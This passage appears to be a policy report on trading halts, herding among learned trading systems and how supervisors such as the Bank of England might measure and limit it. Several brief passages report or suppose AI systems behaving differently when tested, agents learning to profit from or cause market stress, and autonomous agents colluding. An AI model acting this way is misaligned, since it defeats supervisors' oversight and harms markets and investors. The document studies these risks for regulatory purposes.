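In January 2017 the SEC also approved a new way to end a pause. Until then, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the share's main exchange had not reopened it. Now the pause lasts until the main exchange reopens the share, and nobody may trade it without a price band (Federal Register, 2017). The main exchange can extend the pause if its auction can't match buyers and sellers within set limits (NYSE, *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12*).

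### May 2, 2022

The fall in European share prices on May 2, 2022 resulted mainly from a failure of controls at Citigroup. A trader in the bank's London office meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered the number in the wrong field and created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it and passed the other $189 billion to an execution algorithm that was supposed to sell the shares over the rest of the day.

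The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the mistaken basket, across several European exchanges before the trader canceled the order. Britain had a public holiday that day. Sweden's main share index fell by as much as 8% within minutes but recovered most of the loss before the close.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup's London business a total of £61.6 million in 2024. They found that no control rejected the whole basket. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without reading them all. The bank was also too slow to act on internal alerts.

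The exchanges' limits on single shares did not prevent the sharp fall, though better limits might have made it smaller. A size limit that nobody could override would have prevented it. In October 2023 ESMA issued guidance on how national supervisors should assess circuit breakers. The EU revised its trading law the next year, which led ESMA to propose standards for exchanges.

A learned trading system could make an equally large error without a typing mistake, for example by confusing a number of shares with an amount of money. A fixed limit on order value would catch this error too, because the limit applies regardless of why the order is too large.

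### Falls that halts don't stop

As in Wang and Saxena's simulation, a steady enough decline can stay inside a moving price band. If a share drops by r percent a minute and trades arrive evenly, its price stays about 2.5r percent below the average of the past five minutes. The rules update the reference price only when it would change by at least 1%, which can add up to one more percentage point. The price of a large company's share therefore stays inside a 5% band if:

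2.5r + 1 < 5

This holds for any r below 1.6. A share falling 1.5% a minute would lose about a quarter of its value in 20 minutes without triggering a pause. A static limit would be triggered by that fall, so exchanges have good reason to use both kinds. In the United States, the automatic daytime limit with a fixed reference applies only to the whole market.

Halts also leave crowded positions in place. In August 2007 the quantitative funds lost money for three days while the S&P 500 rose on two of those days, so a halt triggered by the index would not have stopped the losses. Halting individual shares would only have delayed the sales, since the funds would still have had too much debt when trading resumed. The delay could have helped if it gave the funds time to find new money or a buyer for the whole portfolio.

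Related markets may stay open during a halt. In March 2020, exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 options trades that went through after the market-wide halts began. Nasdaq's options exchanges have since sped up their response. Halts are much harder to coordinate across countries, or between shares and assets that trade mostly outside exchanges. Several firms told ESMA that bond prices form mainly away from trading venues, so a large price change on a venue often doesn't mean disorderly trading.

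### Could learned traders anticipate a halt?

The rules for halts are public, and a program can easily calculate how close the market is to the next threshold. The E-mini evidence suggests that traders as a group already behave differently near a halt, but it doesn't separate learned trading systems from other programs or from people.

The experiments with learned traders don't show whether traders sell early when a halt is near, either. Wang and Saxena included an exchange pause in their simulation, but their agents' responses came from a set of situations that didn't mention halts, so the agents had no reason to sell before one. Dou and colleagues showed that Q-learners can learn to change their behavior after a large price move. A program could probably learn in the same way to respond to the price's distance from a halt threshold if its training included enough halts.

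Market-wide halts have occurred on only five days in the United States since 1988, too few to provide much training data. Pauses in single shares are far more common. More than 10,000 occurred in 2025, and a program trained on them might learn to sell just before a pause or buy when trading resumes. Most of those pauses were in smaller companies' shares, where early selling would also move prices most. A language model may not need data on past halts, because its training text probably describes the 7% rule.

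Early selling would amplify a fall, but learned traders might also help by bringing cash to the reopening auction. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the traders have borrowed money and whether they judge the price too low. Nobody has measured either effect for learned traders.

A halt could also synchronize the orders of slow agents. Wang and Saxena's agents decide once every four minutes, at different times, which spreads out their selling. During a five-minute pause, all of them would reach a decision. If most decided to sell, their orders would arrive together when trading resumed. There might be enough buyers in the reopening auction to absorb them, or the share might reopen at a much lower price.

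Exchanges could make halts harder to anticipate by keeping some details secret. ESMA proposed that exchanges publish information every year on when their circuit breakers had triggered, but dropped the requirement after some firms objected that very detailed data could help manipulators. Exchanges would still report to regulators, and the proposed standards keep the basic design of the circuit breakers public. If thresholds were secret, honest traders could no longer tell when they might be unable to sell, and might reduce their positions earlier to be safe.

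## How supervisors could measure and preserve diversity among traders

Trading halts take effect only after prices have moved a long way. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee financial firms, could act earlier if they knew which traders were likely to sell together. They could check how similar firms are in their orders, holdings, model and data suppliers, and responses to a common test. Central banks have begun working on such tests, mainly through Project Logos, an experiment with simulated language-model investors.

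### Counting buyers and sellers

The best-known measure of herding comes from a 1992 study of American pension fund managers by the economists Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. It compares the number of traders who bought a share over some period with the number who sold it:

H = |B / (B + S) − p| − A

B is the number of buyers, S is the number of sellers, and p is the proportion of buyers across all shares in that period. A is the average gap expected if every trader independently bought with probability p. An average H above zero indicates herding in the loose sense, because the counts don't distinguish between traders copying one another and traders reacting to the same news.

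Suppose ten firms each trade the same four stocks in one day. Half of all their decisions are purchases, so p is 50%. If the firms decided independently, the proportion buying a given stock would differ from p by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

| Share | Firms buying | Firms selling | Gap from 50% | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 30% | 17.7% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 30% | 17.7% |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0% | −12.3% |
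| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0% | −12.3% |

The average H is 2.7%. By coincidence, Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny found the same average for the pension fund managers and considered it low. Four shares are far too few to support a conclusion, since ten independent firms would split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time.

A serious flaw in the measure is that it misses general selling, which shared risk rules tend to cause. It detects only crowding into or out of particular shares. If all ten firms sell all four shares in a crash, p is zero, no share differs from the average, and H is also zero. A supervisor could fix this by keeping p at its usual level. With p held at 50%, H in the crash would be 37.7%.

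The formula also counts a firm that sells $1 million the same as one that sells $1 billion. Supervisors who know the size and time of each order can instead calculate the decision correlation between firms, and from that the effective number of traders. They would need to do this separately for turbulent days, when correlations may be much higher, but such days provide little data.

Both calculations require records that identify the firm behind each order, which many regulators have. To study learned trading systems, supervisors would also have to know which orders came from them. The European Union's 2018 rules on transaction reports added a code for the algorithm responsible for a trade, but each firm assigns its own codes, so two firms running the same vendor's model report different codes. A shared code for the underlying model and its version would let supervisors compare trading by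 model across firms.

### Holdings, suppliers and common tests

Supervisors can spot a danger before anyone sells by checking how much portfolios overlap. But a score for how similar two portfolios are, like the one Meng and Chen used, leaves out how hard the assets are to sell. Suppose five funds each hold £200 million of a bond that trades £100 million a day, and that selling more than a tenth of daily volume would noticeably move the price. To avoid that, one fund would need 20 days to sell its holding, and all five together would need 100. If the bond traded £10 billion a day, all five could sell in one day, but their similarity score would be the same.

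Supervisors need data on trading volume and borrowing as well as holdings. Large hedge funds report some of this data confidentially, but usually every quarter, which is too infrequent to track positions that change within hours. Holdings can also mislead supervisors about what traders will do. On February 5, 2018, leveraged long and inverse volatility products held opposite positions, yet both had to buy VIX futures.

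The concentration of model providers is easier to measure. A standard index sums the squares of their market shares. If three vendors each supply a third of firms, the index is 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33. If two of those vendors secretly rely on the same underlying model, the true figure is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.56. Firms may be unable to tell a supervisor about such links. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record industry and academic experts discussing how little firms can see of their providers' model design, performance changes and update schedules.

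Even a correct count of providers can overstate or understate the diversity among traders. Ross and colleagues found that different companies' models can place correlated orders, and in Anand and colleagues' simulated fund, copies of one model disagreed.

To compare how trading systems behave, a supervisor could ask 50 firms to run theirs, disconnected from the market, on the same fictional crash and report the orders. Each firm could run the test with its loss limits on and then off, which would show whether the learned model or the hand-written limits caused the selling. The test can also include events that have never happened.

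Firms could adjust their systems to look good in a test they expected. A learned system might also behave differently in a test than in a market. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cited evidence that some AI models behave differently when tested.

| Measure | Data needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of buyers and sellers | Each firm's trades | Size of trades; general selling, unless p is fixed |
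| Decision correlation | Size and time of each firm's orders | Behavior in kinds of stress that haven't yet occurred |
| Overlap of holdings | Positions, borrowing and market volume | Opposite positions that lead to the same orders |
| Concentration of providers | Each firm's models, data and suppliers | Agreement between different models; hidden shared suppliers |
| Response to a common test | Access to firms' systems, or their reported orders | Behavior outside the tested scenarios |

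None of these measures shows by itself that similar trading makes prices worse or endangers the financial system.

### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements launched Project Logos on June 4, 2026, with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. The project studies how language-model agents behave as portfolio managers in a simulated market. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), it was motivated by concern that financial firms could make more similar decisions if they use the same language models.

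The researchers are building an agent-based model, a simulation in which the combined choices of many separate decision-makers determine the market outcome. Some of the managers are language-model agents, and others follow fixed rules. The researchers plan to compare how the two kinds divide their money among investments under the same conditions. They want to learn how the agents interpret information, how they respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated.

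The BIS's *Project Logos* poster says the project also aims to study amplification under stress and ways to shape the agents' behavior. The project plans to produce a working prototype and a report covering the simulation's design, the experiments, the agents' behavior, ways to measure it, and ideas for further research. The Bank of England was still working on the project in late November.

The fixed-rule managers are a useful addition to earlier experiments because language-model agents might herd no more than the simple software they replace. But the comparison depends heavily on which rules the researchers choose. Language-model agents will look varied next to managers that all sell when volatility doubles, since those managers' decisions will be almost perfectly correlated, but the same agents will look like a herd next to managers whose rules are all different. The most informative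 comparison would use the mix of rules that real funds follow, but supervisors know that mix only partly.

Breeden said the purpose was, more specifically, to find out which aspects of an agent's design could drive herding. Researchers could change one feature at a time, such as the model, instructions, news source or loss limit, and measure how correlated the agents' orders are after each change. If changing the model made little difference but changing the loss limit made a large one, a rule about model providers would be a poor remedy.

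Portfolio management is slower than market making, so the project is probably more relevant to episodes like August 2007 than to the Flash Crash. Its agents are stand-ins built by central banks, so firms don't have to reveal their own systems. But a firm's agent will have private data, different instructions and hand-written limits, any of which could change how it trades.

### Asking real firms what they would do

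The Bank of England had already run a slower kind of simulation with real firms, its system-wide exploratory scenario of 2023 and 2024. The Bank asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms how they would respond to a severe ten-day market shock. It combined their answers, worked out how those responses would affect the market, and asked the firms to respond again.

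Asking twice matters because a firm may not know, when it first answers, that others also plan to sell. Suppose ten funds each say they would sell £300 million of government bonds after a 2% price fall, and each expects to find buyers easily. The Bank estimates that these sales, £3 billion in total, would lower prices by another 1.5%. When it tells the funds, three reply that the combined 3.5% fall would breach their borrowing limits and force them to sell more.

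In the real exercise, some funds expected to borrow more from banks during the shock than the banks were willing to lend. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025) said the exercise had explored the kind of joint deleveraging that similar AI strategies could make worse. It listed future exercises on AI as a possible source of information and noted that these could also use AI.

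The two methods have opposite weaknesses. The system-wide exercise involved the firms that would trade in a crisis, but their staff had weeks to consider their answers, and people may mispredict what their software will do in a few seconds. Logos can repeat a crisis thousands of times and record every order, but it includes no real firms. If firms ran their own trading systems through several rounds of the same scenario, supervisors would get some of the advantages of both. That would take more cooperation from firms than either method does now.

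### What the Bank of England has observed

The Bank of England has published more on AI herding than most authorities, and its officials have usually separated what they see from what they think could happen. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. His *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) considers a future in which neural networks (software that learns by adjusting many layers of numerical connections) choose and carry out trades. He said the risks came from possible future systems, not from anything he was seeing in the market.

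Hall thought that such systems would probably make trading more correlated and amplify shocks more, but he called this an intuition. He argued that markets are diverse partly because each person can take in only a little information, and different people take in different parts. Programs that can read everything lose that source of variety. He also accepted that a market made up entirely of machines might be just as diverse as one of people.

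The April 2025 report was based partly on conversations with high-speed trading firms and hedge funds. These firms usually built their own models, and no single technique generally did better than the others. This is some evidence against a monoculture among the most sophisticated traders, at least at that time. Most neural networks operated within fixed rules and under human supervision, and autonomous trading models did not appear to be widely used.

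The Bank of England also described ways AI could make markets safer. Better risk management might leave fewer funds unprepared for a price fall, and more personalized investments might reduce correlations. But an autonomous system might also learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause it. The Bank did not estimate how likely any of these outcomes were.

In October 2025 Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He said that if the Bank found a problem, it would tend to raise it first with the firms and then with regulators. Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden rejected this in a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026, writing that the Bank was running scenario analysis and simulations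 and that its tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

By June 2026 the tone was more urgent, although the evidence on trading had changed little. Breeden told a central banking conference that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She said agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility.

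Breeden also raised the idea of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a market collapse. She presented this as a question for research, along with whether agents' goals could include the public interest. The Bank has not proposed a rule for such guardrails.

A trading halt aimed at faulty AI would be difficult to design because it would have to identify which orders came from AI and whether those orders were mistaken. Existing exchange halts respond to prices, which everyone can see. In the first minute of a crash, agents selling on a hoax look the same as agents selling on true news. Halting only the AI agents would also stop any that were buying.

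Hall returned to the subject in a speech titled *Principals and Agents* on November 11, 2026. Jakubowski (2026) reported his warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

Two weeks later, the Bank of England wrote in its November *Financial Stability Report* that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual AI agents and groups of them. It linked these developments mainly to cyber and operational risks. The herding that it said had already moved prices came from hedge funds with similar leveraged bond trades, including trades in French government bonds, and it did not attribute their selling to AI.

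According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions to be limited. It wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. An October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, gives an idea of how much authority that is:

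| Role of the agents | Share of firms reporting it |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within set restrictions | 46% |
| Operate with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Operate with broad autonomy | 2% |

The survey covers all kinds of financial work, so it counts a firm whose agents answer customers' questions the same as one whose agents trade. Because its questions are about AI agents, it may also miss learned systems that affect trading indirectly. Hall believed in 2024 that some firms used neural networks to find trading signals, which they then put into conventional programs. Those programs could trade alike if their signals came from the same kind of learned model.

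### Competing proposals

The European Systemic Risk Board is an EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system. In December 2025, its scientific advisers recommended policy changes that included adjusting banks' capital and liquidity requirements, improving circuit breakers, labeling financial products that use AI, and making the providers and users of AI bear some of the risk. They also recommended more staff and better technology for supervisors. Many of these measures would help regardless of why traders sold together, but supervisors could not use them to measure how similar the traders were.

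In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named correlated trading as one of the main risks of AI. In October 2025 it suggested indicators that authorities could use to monitor AI, but noted that most were at an early stage. On June 10, 2026, it began consulting on responsible adoption of AI by financial firms. Business Quarter reports that the consultation's 12 practices cover areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. A firm could follow good practice in all four areas and still run the same model as its competitors.

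Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada have argued since 2024 that authorities need their own AI systems. Both expect AI to make financial crises much faster. If software decides for every bank and fund whether to keep lending or withdraw its money, a run that once took days could be over in minutes, before officials could meet to respond.

They propose direct links between an authority's AI and private firms' systems. The authority could ask each system what it would do if, say, the interest rate on ten-year bonds rose by one percentage point. It would add up the answers, calculate the new market price and ask again, much as the Bank of England did with its 50 firms, but in seconds. They also favor emergency lending that starts automatically under preset conditions, because a committee's decision could come too late.

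The proposal would give supervisors much better information than a quarterly report. However, a system may not do what it says it would do in a hypothetical situation, and its owner has an incentive to make the answers reassuring. Automatic lending could stop a run by assuring traders that cash will be available, but it could also encourage funds to borrow more beforehand. Traders' systems might even learn to sell until the lending begins. An authority that relied on a single AI system would also lack diversity itself, so one mistake could affect how it treated every firm.

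In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) is less hopeful about understanding private AI systems. He argues that agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to interpret or predict the agents. He therefore recommends segmenting markets in a way that preserves a human fallback, and giving central banks simpler and more robust rules.

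Dividing a market into separate segments works even if supervisors can't measure how alike the agents are, but it can make each segment thinner. If the segments kept out arbitrageurs, a large seller in one of them would have to rely on the buyers there, which is how Menkveld and Yueshen explained why prices fell so far in the Flash Crash.

### Which differences to require

If supervisors found that traders were too alike, they could try to make firms use different models, data or risk rules. A requirement for different models would be hard to define, because two firms may adapt one company's model with their own data until the two versions trade quite differently.

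Requiring firms to use different data might help more against false news, because a hoax in one feed would reach fewer traders. But it would also keep some firms from using accurate information, and most feeds carry the same major headlines anyway. Varying risk rules across firms addresses general selling more directly. In Kohli's simulation, this reduced such selling, but adding model providers did not. A supervisor can hardly order one bank to accept more risk than another just to make the two different. It could more easily avoid setting one threshold for every firm, or ask firms to reduce their risk gradually as prices fall.

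Supervisors could also set a target for how similar firms' orders are and leave the method to the firms. A target based on raw similarity would penalize traders who all bought an underpriced share, so the target should cover only the similarity that remains after accounting for mispricing, as in the work of Ross and colleagues. This adjustment is harder in a real market because, unlike in their experiment, nobody knows the fair value.

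### Would anyone keep a worse model?

Preserving variety may mean some firms keep using models that perform worse. Hall expected traders to eventually agree on the best way to build a model, after which nobody would have a financial reason to pay for alternatives. He also expected traders to borrow more as money crowded into one strategy, as the quantitative funds did before August 2007.

A less accurate model can still make the market price more accurate if its mistakes are different. Suppose the errors of the best model have a variance of 1 and those of a second model have a variance of 1.5. If half the money in a market follows each model and the price reflects the average of their estimates, the variance of the price error is:

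(1 + 1.5 + 2 × covariance) / 4

The table shows the result for different correlations between the two models' errors.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Variance of the price error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.87 |
| 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 |

If everyone used the best model, the variance would be 1. The worse model therefore improves the price if the correlation is below about 0.61 and damages it above that. In the prediction-market experiment described earlier, the errors of agents from different model families had a correlation of 0.40. If learned trading systems were similar, a moderately worse model would be worth keeping.

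A firm that kept a worse model for the sake of diversity would bear the cost, while most of the benefit would go to others. Its investors might leave long before the model proved useful. A supervisor could pay firms to maintain alternatives or require large firms to run more than one model, but either policy might preserve models that are simply bad. Whether a worse model is worth supporting depends on how closely its errors correlate with those of other models, so supervisors would have to measure that first.

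This problem may partly correct itself, because a trader with a different model can profit by betting against a shared mistake, as long as any lenders are willing to wait for the bet to pay off.

### Secret models and public warnings

Trading firms guard their models closely because competitors who knew when a fund would sell could sell first, as traders did to the portfolio insurers in 1987. A supervisor that collected models, instructions and loss limits from every large firm would also be a valuable target for hackers.

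Supervisors can reduce this risk by collecting less information. They could send a test scenario to firms and ask only for the resulting orders, or calculate a warning measure from the total orders of a group, as Kohli suggests. Keeping the models inside the firms would make the results harder to check, because a supervisor couldn't easily confirm that a firm had tested the version it uses in the market.

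Supervisors would also have to decide whether to publish the results. The Bank of England noted in April 2025 that the Financial Stability Board was consulting on greater public disclosure of a market's total positions and liquidity. A fund that learned how many others held its trade might reduce its position or borrow less, but if every fund learned this at the same time, they might all try to exit at once. Publishing broad totals regularly, starting while positions are small, would be safer than issuing a sudden warning once they are large.

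### Are the existing rules enough?

Herding, excessive borrowing and market manipulation all existed before learned trading systems, and regulators already have rules and tools to deal with them. In Britain, for example, senior managers can be personally accountable for failures in the areas they run. In April 2025, the Bank of England considered existing tools relevant to AI herding, but said that work on borrowing by funds might need adjusting if AI significantly increased correlations. Greater reliance on the same models or providers might also require new forms of oversight.

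The best argument for relying on existing tools is that limits on borrowing reduce forced selling whether traders share a language model, a volatility formula or a view on French bonds, so supervisors don't have to find out what they share. These limits help much less with flash crashes, in which traders may withdraw their bids or sell without having borrowed.

Rules on individual responsibility are less effective against herding. A manager can test a model, monitor it and switch it off, but usually can't see that 30 other firms are running a similar one. Laws against manipulation are also hard to apply when programs arrive at the same harmful behavior through a shared learning bias, without any plan or agreement.

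By June 2026 Breeden had moved further from the view that existing rules are enough. She said the rules had not been designed for autonomous agents and that involving a person in every action an agent takes was probably unrealistic.

Supervisors could start collecting data without settling this dispute. The Bank of England said they might later need reports of AI-related incidents and more structured information from traders about how they use AI. Its April 2025 table listed providers' market shares as a source of information on operational failures, such as an outage at a major supplier. For AI in trading, the Bank relied on surveys, conversations with firms, outside research and data on volatility and positions. Linking the two sets of information would let supervisors check whether firms that share a provider also trade alike.
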